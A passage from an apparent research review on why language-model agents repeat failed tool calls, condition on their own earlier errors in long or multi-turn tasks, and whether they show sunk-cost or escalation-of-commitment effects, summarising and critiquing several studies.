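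Deleting the failed attempt had the worst results, raising repeats from 31% to 80%, because it returned the model to its original context, where greedy decoding makes the same choice again. Yang recommends clearing failed attempts so they don't contaminate later ones, but Gumaan's result shows that a harness also has to change something before the retry, by adding information or sampling less predictably.

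Only the instruction improved task success. Gumaan writes in one passage that success rose with the description, but the reported results show it fell from 10 tasks to 8. A difference of two is hard to interpret with 24 tasks. Besides repeating calls, the model wrote ordinary sentences for 18% of its actions, where the harness expected a call. Preventing repeats gave it more chances to act, but it couldn't reliably use them.

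### Mistakes the model was already likely to make

The failed calls in the first experiment were artificial, because greedy decoding never produced any of them before the failure was in the context. An agent's real mistakes are different, because they happen when the model assigns the wrong action a high probability.

*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this difference using Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. The eight models again had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. When a wrong move was made by altering a correct one or chosen at random, seeing it in the record again made the models more likely to repeat it, by an average of 1.38 nats per token. Almost all of this increase came from copying. The effect was clear in four models, while Llama-3.2-1B became less likely to repeat a move after seeing it in the record.

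The result reversed for wrong moves among a model's own top three choices, which the record made less likely by 1.34 nats per token. The table groups all the moves by how likely they were before the attempt and shows how often greedy decoding would choose the moves in each group.

| Probability before the attempt | No record | Failed move and error | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
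| Above 30% | 91% | 38% | 60% |

Writing a move into the context seems to pull its probability toward a middling level, whether it was high or low before. Gumaan measured a slope of 0.18 between a move's log-probability per token before and after it was written into the context. At that slope, two one-token moves that started 10 nats apart, a ratio of about 22,000 to 1, would end up 1.8 nats apart, or about 6 to 1. Any change to the context would cause some levelling, but the slope was 0.75 when the harness described the failure without naming the move, so most of the levelling came from writing out the move.

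For agents, this means that the large push toward repetition in the August result mostly concerns calls the model wouldn't have made on its own. Gumaan accepts this reading but didn't test it on tool calls. In the games, the record reduced the mistakes the model was already likely to make, as Manus expects, but many remained. Whatever made the model choose the move in the first place explains the remaining repeats better than copying does, since writing the move out made repeats less common.

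It also explains why deletion does so badly, since deletion removes a record that was helping. When two of the models played freely, 72% of their failed moves repeated an earlier failure under the standard harness, compared with 94% under deletion. The description (75%) and the instruction (71%) made little difference. Blocking the failed text reduced exact repeats to 3%, but the share of illegal moves only fell from 81% to 79% because the models mostly replaced one illegal move with another.

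The push toward repetition was clear for illegal moves, but it was too small to distinguish from zero for legal moves that lost the game or made the puzzle unsolvable. Although only 23 positions involved such legal moves, the result makes it harder to explain a bad but legal strategy, such as the opening in the stone game, by copying alone.

Gumaan also compared five versions of OLMo 2 1B, published at different stages of its training, to find where the effect arises. The base model already showed it, which fits a copying habit learned from predicting text. Training on example answers changed it little. Most of it disappeared after *preference tuning*, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. That training removed the tendency to copy but didn't improve the model's use of the error message. Results from one small model can't establish whether other kinds of preference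 tuning would do the same.

### Evidence from larger models

None of the work described here repeats the corrective-gain measurement on a larger model or on one that reasons before acting. The closest test is in *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which counts a *loop* whenever an agent makes the same call with the same arguments and gets exactly the same result, whether or not the call failed. Its main model was Qwen3-8B, and its main tasks were coding problems that the agent solves through tool calls.

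Chen and colleagues altered the context at 150 points where the agent had repeated a call. They then sampled the agent's next action eight times for each version of the context, so the action didn't always have to be the most likely one.

| What the context contained | Agent made the call |
|---|---|
| History up to just before the call first ran | 73.7% |
| The same, plus a note that the agent had proposed the call | 73.9% |
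| The same, plus a note of the proposed call and its result | 29.0% |
| Full history, with the record of the call | 16.5% |
| Full history, with the record deleted | 53.3% |

Deleting the record therefore increased repetition in a larger model too, even with random sampling, although Gumaan had expected such sampling to soften the effect. At 300 other points that Chen and colleagues hadn't selected for loops, the agent repeated its latest call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it.

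These results are compatible with Gumaan's, because the agent was already likely to make these calls, and in the games a record reduced repetition in that situation. Repetition fell when the text of the call was present, so copying isn't the main reason this agent repeated itself. The test doesn't show how a record affects an unlikely call in an 8-billion-parameter model.

Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of tasks even with its full history. Larger models also looped, including Qwen3-32B in 26% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 21%. A model that can choose the right tool can still repeat steps. *Stop Going in Circles* reports that Jev-1.13.0 picked the right tool in all 200 single-step tests but repeated steps in 159 of 334 longer tasks, and failed 135 of those 159.

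Qwen3-8B looped in 57.3% of tasks when the harness summarised its older history to save space, and several simple remedies failed. The rate was 58.7% with a reminder when the agent got stuck, and 65.7% with a penalty on repeated tokens. A blocker that refused repeated calls and returned their earlier results stopped most loops from running. But the agent still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and its success rate hardly changed. Blocking text in Gumaan's smaller model had much the same outcome.

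Better feedback may still help, even though Gumaan found that error wording hardly matters. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) studied agents that try again after a validator rejects their work, and found that structured feedback improved the repairs. Gumaan measured something narrower, the probability of writing one particular string again. A good explanation could help a model find the right call without making the old one much less likely.

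Reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will use good feedback. *Feedback Friction* (2025) tested models up to Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, giving them feedback from a second model that had the correct answers. Their accuracy still levelled off below what they could have reached by using all the feedback. Most of the strongest model's remaining errors came from resistance to the feedback rather than from poor feedback. This failure is related, but the test concerned wrong answers and didn't measure whether recording an action makes a model more likely to repeat it.

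Chen and colleagues had more success with preference tuning. They paired each repeated call with the first later action that broke the loop, and trained the model to prefer the later action. This needed no correct answers or human labels. Qwen3-8B went from looping in 57.3% of tasks to 6.1%, and its average task took 4.7 steps instead of 15. Its success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. In Qwen3-32B, loops fell from 38.5% to 12.9% of tasks and the success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

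A further test compared the smaller model before and after training at 250 points where the untrained agent had looped. The trained agent repeated the call 6% of the time, down from 15.6%, and submitted a final answer 24% of the time, up from 3.6%. It was no more likely to choose the action that had originally broken the loop.

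## Long tasks in which the record fills with the model's own errors

An agent can get worse at a long task without repeating itself. Its performance may fall because the context is long or because the context contains errors. People often call both problems "trouble with long context", but they need different remedies. A harness can shorten a record that is too long, but a short record full of errors would still hurt performance.

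Length alone hurts some older models. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* put filler between the facts of a problem and the question about them. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and even when the model couldn't attend to the filler at all. The competition for attention that Liu blames can't explain that last drop, because nothing was competing with the relevant text. The effect varied by model. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths problems, while Gemini gained 6.

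### A running sum with planted errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured both effects with a task that never gets harder. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model doesn't need to plan, because the word it receives determines each step.

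All but the two smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models almost always got the first turn right. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate of 5% per turn would be enough to cause this, so the result alone doesn't show that the model got worse during the task. Sinha and colleagues therefore also measured *turn accuracy*, the share of turns on which the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Turn accuracy fell as the task went on, so the models were getting worse.

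To find out why, the researchers wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. If $A_t(e)$ is the accuracy at turn $t$ after a history with error rate $e$, and $A_1$ the accuracy on the first turn, the loss has two parts:

$$A_1 - A_{100}(e) = \underbrace{A_1 - A_{100}(0)}_{\text{long but correct history}} + \underbrace{A_{100}(0) - A_{100}(e)}_{\text{errors in the history}}.$$

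Both parts contributed to the decline. The first shrank as models got larger, and it nearly vanished in three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B), which were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. The second, the self-conditioning effect, remained even in these models, which became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

The first part measures more than length, because a correct history still contains 99 old totals that look much like the one the model needs. The second part is a cleaner measure of the effect of errors, because the histories differ only in how many answers are wrong. Copying an earlier answer word for word can't explain much of it, because the total changes on almost every turn. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing a text in the way its beginning implies, and describe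 the result as a drift toward a personality that makes errors. This is close to the persona explanation, but they didn't test it by changing the model's role or attributing the errors to someone else.

### Reasoning, checking and forgetting

Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The harness deleted the reasoning after each turn, and the models didn't refer to their earlier totals when they reasoned. Presumably they worked out the sum again from the words. If so, they avoided the errors by ignoring their record, which wouldn't help an agent that has to learn from its failures.

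The kind of reasoning matters. Unlike the Qwen3 models, the Gemma3 models were only prompted to reason step by step, not trained to, and they still self-conditioned. Their earlier reasoning had to stay in the context because they stopped reasoning when it was removed, so the planted histories contained faulty reasoning as well as faulty answers.

Sinha and colleagues also tried telling models to check their last total and redo the whole sum before continuing. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled up the context and accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Majority voting, in which the model answers several times and the harness keeps the most common answer, helped Gemma3 12B only slightly, far less than step-by-step reasoning with about as many tokens.

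A sliding window, in which the harness kept only the most recent turns, worked better, and Gemma3 12B lasted longer the shorter the window was. This supports managing the context actively, but a window both removes errors and shortens the context, so the result doesn't show which change helped. The method also suits this task unusually well because the model needs only the last total and the next word. An agent comparing strategies would lose the results that show which one is failing.

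### Losing count

The parts of a long task don't all fail together. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records and had it answer without reasoning. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had seen, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of adding. Its answers stayed in the context.

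With nothing added, the model never lost count in 20 runs totalling 8,000 steps. It made few errors in copying the code and adding the numbers, which Serval calls local processing, but it got worse at recognising duplicates. The chance of a first duplicate error rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Most of the late errors were failures to recognise codes from 150 or 300 records earlier, or false alarms about new codes. The model handled codes that came back after 5 or 40 records as well late in the run as early. The rise also appeared when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, although few errors remained in that comparison. Self-conditioning therefore probably isn't the main cause here, and the growing number of codes to remember is a likelier one.

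Serval then placed extra text before each new record. The text didn't stay in the history, so at step 100 even the longest block made the prompt only 14% longer.

| Text before each record | Runs in which the model lost count | Chance per step of a first duplicate error | Local processing errors per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 0.39% | 0.77% |
| List of codes seen so far | 20 of 20 | 0.19% | 0.57% |
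| Irrelevant prose and invented codes | 20 of 20 | 0.48% | 0.58% |
| The rules again | 6 of 8 | 14% | 0.69% |

Counting suffered most, and local processing hardly changed. The list of codes helped the model recognise duplicates but made it lose count. The list disrupted counting sooner than the longer block of irrelevant prose did, which is hard to explain by length. In a further test, the model lost count about as early and as often with a list of irrelevant codes in the same format as it did with the real list.

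In another test, Serval made one of the model's own counts 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. This differs from self-conditioning because the model made no new mistakes and kept adding one, as the task required. An agent that has written down a false conclusion, such as that a tool doesn't work, might keep relying on it in the same way.

Stating the correct count before every message fixed the problem within two steps. It also prevented errors when irrelevant prose came before each record. Over 200 steps, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs with the prose alone, in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder, and in none with the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. In the 15 runs where it could be tested, the model recovered for at least five steps in eight, but lost count again in four of those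 eight. Both methods require a harness that can supply the right answer, which is easy for a count but much harder for the choice of strategy.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often give an assistant an incomplete request and add details later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, imitated this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. Another model plays the user and reveals at most one piece per turn. In one maths problem, the simulated user first asks only how long it will be before a boy is ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and two melt every 15 minutes. The conversation ends when the assistant gives a correct answer or the pieces run out.

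The 15 models tested, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. GPT-4.1 fell from 93 to 46 on database queries and from 92 to 71 on maths problems. The models kept 95.1% of their original score when the pieces came as a bulleted list in one message, so splitting the instructions lost little information. Length is also a poor explanation for the drop, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable when the instruction came in just two pieces.

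The models lost some ability, but mostly they became less consistent. Each one attempted every instruction ten times. Their near-best scores (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between near-best and near-worst scores more than doubled. Laban and colleagues conclude that once a model goes wrong in a conversation, it doesn't recover.

One such wrong turn is answering too early. On the programming and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Early answerers did worse even though they had more chances, since any correct attempt counted. But the models chose when to answer, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of problems they answered early. Averaged over the 15 models, scores on these two tasks were about 80 with complete instructions and 55 with split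 ones. Even if every conversation had scored 64.4, that would have recovered only a little over a third of the loss.

The length of the answers also suggests that models build on their earlier attempts. Even correct programs were 27% longer after a split instruction than after a complete one. Restating all the pieces in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59 to 77, but the average was 91 when the same list was given with no conversation before it. Both final messages contain everything the model needs, so something in the earlier conversation must account for the 14-point difference.

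The two reasoning models here, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Laban and colleagues point out that these models write longer replies, which tend to contain more assumptions.

### How 2026 models do

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a 100-point scale, splitting the instructions lowered scores by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5, 19 for GPT-4o, 21 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22 for Qwen3-14B. The newest commercial models still lost points, though fewer than GPT-4o. These are differences in points, so they can't be compared directly with the 39% above. The study limited replies to 1,000 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

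Li and colleagues tested how much of the drop came from the models' own replies. They kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss. In a smaller set of 264, it rose by 6.9 points with the single word and by 6.8 when they repeated the word to match the length of the original reply. Shortening the context therefore had no measurable benefit beyond that of removing the replies' content.

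Removing the model's replies changed the average score only slightly, but it raised scores by 22 points on tasks that call software functions and lowered them by 13 on programming, perhaps because the model needs its earlier code. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these results would have changed on any second attempt. Still, a harness that always deleted the model's replies would discard a lot of useful work.

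*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from real chat logs. A user received code for one method of displaying data, then asked for a different method. The model switched, but it carried over a setting from the old method and introduced a bug. Without its earlier reply in the context, it wrote correct code. An agent can therefore change strategy and still make errors by keeping parts of the old one.

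Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue instead that the main problem is a mismatch between what the user means and what the model assumes, and that the model is able to do the task. A training result supports their claim about ability. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to split instructions as the same models would respond to complete ones. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, without learning from any stronger model.

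### From slips to losing strategies

The running-sum task leaves out most of what makes a losing strategy hard to abandon. The plan is correct, so a model that makes a slip should continue with it. The model gets no feedback that its earlier totals were wrong, and it has no alternative plan to switch to. The experiment therefore shows that a record of errors can make execution worse, but it can't show that such a record makes a model stick with a bad plan.

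Self-conditioning could still contribute indirectly to keeping a losing strategy. If past errors make an agent worse at whatever it does next, a better strategy may produce poor results when the agent first tries it, giving the agent a reason to return to the old one. None of these studies tests this. Tasks with split instructions are closer to a real strategy problem, because the model can choose an early assumption that later information contradicts. But the simulated user only adds facts, so the model isn't ignoring an explicit report of failure. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) includes users who reject an answer, and reports that frontier models handle clarifications, rejections and revisions worse than matched single-message requests.

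Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a failed approach influences the next one, in *Contextual Drag*. They gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each, and asked for a new solution. On puzzles that require making 24 from four given numbers, Qwen3-32B solved 78% with no earlier solution in the context, 43% with one wrong solution and 25% with two. Telling models outright that the solution was wrong didn't restore their performance. Their new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong one than solutions written from scratch were.

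This limits the claim that reasoning cures self-conditioning, since models from the same Qwen3 family were unaffected by wrong totals in the running sum. A plausible reason for the difference is that they could ignore their old totals, whereas Cheng and colleagues made them examine the wrong solutions. Stronger models were much less affected. With one wrong solution in the context, GPT-5's score fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on one set of competition problems and didn't fall on another.

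The wrong solutions came from the three open-weight models that did best on each task, so some models may have seen their own work. But models that hadn't written any of the solutions also did worse, so a bias toward their own answers can't be the whole explanation. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own solutions, and its accuracy gradually declined. When it instead made independent attempts and the most common answer was used as the final one, accuracy rose steadily with the number of attempts.

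There is less evidence from agents doing realistic work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed another team's notes on failed runs and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). Their examples include an agent that kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. Nobody altered these runs to find the cause, so this behavior could equally be a bad search strategy, copying or a failure to act on what the agent knew.

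*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) stresses that the running sum alone doesn't establish how models perform on long real-world tasks, and cites the SWE-Milestone benchmark as closer to what is needed. SWE-Milestone compares agents that start each stage of a software project from a standard version of the code with agents that continue from their own. This comparison can show how much an agent's earlier work holds it back, but that work includes design decisions as well as mistakes, and separating their effects would take another experiment.

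## Investing again in a failing division

The running-sum task gave the model no plan to abandon. In 1976, the organisational researcher Barry Staw designed an experiment in which the main decision is whether to keep backing an earlier choice. Participants play a financial executive at a company whose profits are falling. They study past results and give $10 million in research money to one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Five years later in the story, they see how both divisions have done and divide another $20 million between them. Some participants see that the division they chose has kept losing money while the other has recovered, and the rest see the reverse. A comparison group makes only the second decision, after reading that someone else made the first.

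The comparison group matters because giving a lot to a failing division isn't a mistake in itself. A struggling division may need research money more than a healthy one. Escalation of commitment is the *extra* money that people give it because they chose it. If $M$ is the average amount that goes to the division funded earlier, the effect is

$$E = (M_{\text{own, bad}} - M_{\text{other's, bad}}) - (M_{\text{own, good}} - M_{\text{other's, good}}),$$

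where "own" and "other's" refer to who made the first investment, and "bad" and "good" to its results. Staw found a positive effect. People gave far more to a failing division if they had picked it themselves.

Later attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran it with 365 Polish speakers, a sample 50% larger than Staw's. Their participants gave more money to the successful division, and whether they had chosen that division themselves made no measurable difference. Staw's participants also justified their first choice, which may have strengthened their attachment to it, but the 2021 study left out this step. FORRT's replication database entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists this failure and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies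 Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. A model that doesn't escalate in this task may therefore not differ much from people.

### The same decision given to o4-mini

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran four studies totaling 6,500 trials, all on o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The first study repeats Staw's design with 500 trials per condition. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment.

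| Who made the first investment | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

With these averages, $E$ is −$0.75 million, a small effect in the opposite direction to Staw's. After bad results, o4-mini gave about half a million dollars less to a division it had chosen itself than to one a predecessor had chosen, and it never gave its own choice more than $8 million.

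Subtracting the good-result figures from $20 million leaves $5.59 million and $5.81 million for the division the company hadn't funded earlier, which in Staw's design is the failing one. So a failing division received between about $4.7 million and $5.8 million in every condition, regardless of who had backed it.

This result is evidence against both own-answer bias and a sunk-cost effect in this setting, and it shows that an executive role isn't enough to cause escalation. When the model made the first investment itself, Barkett and colleagues told it that senior management was watching its performance and that its job depended on sound judgment. It still moved most of the money away from its failing choice.

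In a second study, o4-mini advised a vice president who proposed where the $20 million should go. In 500 trials, it never supported putting more money into a failing division, as one would expect from the first study. But it supported moving money out of a failing division only 12.6% of the time, and out of a recovering one 85.8% of the time. It supported reinvesting in a recovering division only 5.6% of the time. Sensible advice would reverse the last three results, and o4-mini did the sensible thing when it divided the money itself. An error in classifying the answers seems more likely than advice this bad, so the study adds little.

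### Two models deciding together

Barkett and colleagues then had two models discuss the $20 million for three rounds of messages, always after bad results. The models escalated in 46.2% of 249 trials when one played a vice president who made the decision and the other only advised, and in 99.2% of 251 trials when they played peers who decided jointly.

Both arrangements allowed the same number of rounds, so discussion length probably doesn't explain the difference. Personal responsibility doesn't explain it either, since it should weigh most on a vice president who decides alone. Barkett and colleagues suggest that seeking consensus reinforces poor decisions. For example, one model might propose staying with the original division and the other might agree to avoid a dispute. Researchers could test this by supplying an opening message that recommends leaving the failing division. If peers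 merely go along with the first proposal, they should agree to leave.

However, the reported figures are inconsistent. The paper lists the consumer division's average share of the money as 46.2% and 99.2%, the same as the escalation rates. Those shares would average 72.8% over all the trials, but the paper gives 48.7%. The gap between peers and the vice president is too large for a small error to remove, but the experiment needs repeating with a clear account of what counted as escalation.

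### An executive with a stake in the failing division

In the last of the four studies, a persona seems to have caused escalation. Over 2,000 trials, o4-mini played a vice president of finance who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was in long decline while its rival was gaining. The vice president's stock options depended on the failing division, and their reputation and job were at risk. They were also going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. Asked to divide $50 million, the model gave the failing division 68.95% on average, and at least 60% in 97.45% of trials.

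In the first study, the same model had given its own failing choice only 23% of the budget. It's reasonable to suspect that the character caused this big difference, but the studies also differ in the size of the budget and in the story leading up to the decision. The fourth study has no arm without the pressures. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split, which may not be what the model would have chosen in such an arm. The study also lacks Staw's comparison group, in which an executive faces the same decision without having backed the division before.

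There is also a simpler explanation, which is that the money served the character's own interests. Suppose an extra million earns the company $0.8 million in the failing division and $1.2 million in the other, and the executive's options pay 2% of whatever the failing division earns. The company does better if the million goes to the healthy division. The executive personally gets $16,000 if it goes to the failing one and nothing otherwise. More generally, let $r_F$ and $r_H$ be the company's return on an extra million in the failing and the healthy division, $s$ the executive's private gain from putting it in the failing one, and $w$ the weight the executive places on the company's interests. The executive prefers the failing division when

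$$s > w\,(r_H - r_F).$$

This condition includes no past spending. An executive unaffected by sunk costs could make the same choice as o4-mini, and the divorce and college fees only make the private gain more valuable. Such a choice would reflect a conflict of interest, which needs different remedies from a failure to learn from bad results.

Changing the character's history and its options separately would distinguish the two explanations:

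| The character | If attachment decides | If self-interest decides |
|---|---|---|
| Championed the failing division, has options in it | Failing division | Failing division |
| Championed the failing division, has options in the healthy one | Failing division | Healthy division |
| Has no history with either, has options in the failing one | Healthy division | Failing division |
| Has no history with either, has no options | Healthy division | Healthy division |

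Barkett and colleagues ran only the first row, where the predictions agree. Even if they had run all four, the result might partly reflect the model following its prompt, which instructed it to weigh the decision as a leader facing sunk costs and concerned about reputation and identity.

The 2,000 trials also contain less information than 2,000 independent decisions would. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61% ($32.3 million), and the upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60% ($41.8 million), so at least a quarter of the answers were exactly 64.61% and at least another quarter were exactly 83.60%. It's strange for so many separate decisions to match, and the paper's narrow confidence interval was calculated as if they were all independent.

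So giving o4-mini a detailed character with a stake in a losing option can probably make it favour that option. But few working agents are given a character with details like stock options or a divorce, and Barkett and colleagues call the scenario extreme.

### No sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested the sunk-cost effect more directly in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model decided whether to continue a project, and the prompt either mentioned an earlier investment or left it out. The effect is the difference in how often the model continued under the two prompts.

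Bose also varied the prompt, the story and the model's persona. The prompt either named the psychological effect under study or presented the decision as routine. The story was either the textbook version or one with invented projects. The model had either no persona or a single-sentence one, which was cooperative and valued group harmony or was sceptical and comfortable with disagreement. This made twelve combinations, each with 160 scored answers per cell. The difference was exactly zero in nine of them and at most 1.9 percentage points in the others. Bose puts the typical human effect at about 35 points and cites earlier tests of eight models in which the effect was weak to negligible.

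The personas and labels could have had an effect, because they changed the same model's behaviour in other experiments. In one, Bose measured how much more often the model chose a sure option over a gamble when the prompt described the outcomes as gains rather than losses. When the prompt named the experiment, the difference was 62 points without a persona and −32 points with the sceptical persona. In another, the model went along with a group's obviously wrong answer 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the famous conformity experiment, and never when it didn't.

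Barkett and colleagues' first study kept Staw's story and, in the version with a predecessor, his dates of 1967 and 1972, so a model might recognise the famous experiment and reproduce its known result. gpt-oss-120B sometimes did that for conformity but not for sunk costs, so recognition doesn't reliably produce escalation.

The null result is narrower than it looks because Bose told the model in the prompts that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective. If the model abandons nearly every project on that advice, mentioning an earlier investment can only show an effect strong enough to overcome the advice. A test with evenly balanced prospects would be more sensitive. Unlike the model in Bose's test, an agent in the middle of a task has to work out for itself that its approach has poor prospects.

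Bose's personas had a temperament but no stake in the project, whereas the executive in Barkett and colleagues' study stood to gain from it. The two results are compatible if the character's stake is what matters, though they come from different models and tasks.

### Persistence in a fishing game

Agents can also persist too long even when they aren't given a persona. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) adapted a game that psychologists had designed to study the sunk-cost effect. The player earns a point for each fishing net it fills with a single kind of animal (crab, octopus or fish). On every turn, it sees how many of each kind are on offer and takes one of the offers. Taking the same kind again adds to the net, but switching kinds empties it first. The offers drift and sometimes jump, so giving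 up a half-full net can be the better choice.

Suppose a net holds 20 animals and the offers stay constant at two crabs or five fish per turn. A player with eight crabs needs six more turns to finish with crabs but only four to start again with fish, so it should switch. With fourteen crabs, it needs only three more turns and should stay. In general, with $c$ animals already in a net of size $T$, and offers of $a$ for the current kind and $b$ for the alternative, switching is faster when

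$$\frac{T}{b} < \frac{T-c}{a}.$$

The crabs already in the net still shorten the work ahead, so they are not a sunk cost in the economist's sense. To account for this, Molinaro and colleagues searched over possible future moves to calculate how much a player would gain by abandoning its net. The *indifference point* is the gain at which a player is as likely to leave as to stay. It is zero for an ideal player, and a higher value means the player stays too long. Each model played 40 times.

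| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Took the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Fewer than people | Too few switches to calculate |

Gemini and Qwen3 overstayed by about as much as people did. GPT-5 stayed longer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched only once in each of ten runs and never in the other thirty. Centaur, the Llama model trained on data from psychology experiments, left too early. It also filled the fewest nets among the players whose totals were reported.

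Qwen3 filled fewer nets than Gemini despite a similar indifference point, partly because it chose worse alternatives when it switched. Gemini may have matched people closely because its training text included the human data, which were public.

These results do not show that the models persisted *because of* what they had put into the net. Planning badly or repeating the last choice would also raise the indifference point. Giving the player a half-full net at the start would help to separate these causes, because the animals would be just as useful but the player would have invested nothing in them.

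The study's main experiment gives some evidence about other causes. After a short practice, players spent 144 turns choosing which of six potions to brew and guessing its recipe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated the previous turn's potion 93% of the time, although only 7% of its attempts worked. It always favoured the first potion on the list. No recipe had more than 24 possible versions, so a systematic search would have found the right one well before the end. GPT-5 repeated its potion equally often, but 87% of its attempts worked, so it was sticking with what worked.

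Cutting the context to as few as the last 12 turns hardly changed which potions the models chose, so a long record is unlikely to cause the repetition. Telling models to act as the university students in the original experiment barely changed GPT-5's repetition rate, which went from 93% to 95%, but reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 53% to 33%. Reasoning step by step reduced Qwen3's rate from 94% to 69% and left GPT-5's at 98%. GPT-5.4, which played through a web browser, tended to choose the same potions and recipes again whether or not they had worked.

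### Described costs and incurred costs

The investment tasks describe a cost in a sentence or two, while in the fishing game the player earns progress and loses it by switching. Even people can respond in opposite ways to investments they read about and investments they make themselves. *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022) found the usual sunk cost bias when participants read hypothetical scenarios. In the study's investment task with real incentives, however, participants who had invested more at the start were less likely to continue.

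A model may be less influenced by a sunk cost described in a story than by one from its own work. Its training text is likely to contain many explanations of the sunk-cost fallacy, and a short story about $10 million already spent closely resembles the examples in them. Twenty fruitless searches aren't labeled as a sunk cost, so the agent has to recognize that they form a failing project before it can apply the lesson.

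Staw's task also differs from a long agent run in how the decision arises. In the task, the model has to divide the money again, so it must consider both options. In a long run, an agent usually continues unless it decides otherwise, and nothing prompts it to compare its approach with an alternative. A model could therefore answer every investment question correctly and still never reconsider its approach while working.

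An agent's earlier work also leaves a record in its context, which can influence the agent in ways unrelated to sunk costs. The agent may copy earlier actions, make new errors because of old ones, or keep relying on earlier conclusions. The record can also contain useful work, such as a nearly full net or a program that needs one more fix, which is a good reason to continue. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, a record of dead-end searches reduced switching by search agents by 63.5 percentage points more than a neutral record of about the same length did. That effect is far larger than any in Bose's experiment, but it can't all be attributed to a sense of wasted effort.

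An experiment could narrow this down by presenting the same past effort to one model in different forms. One copy of the agent could read a sentence saying that it had already made twenty searches, another could receive the twenty searches as its own earlier turns, and a third could receive them as a colleague's. If the two full records reduced switching equally and the sentence did not reduce it, the content of the searches would explain the agent's persistence better than its investment in them.

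## Continuing a search that has led nowhere

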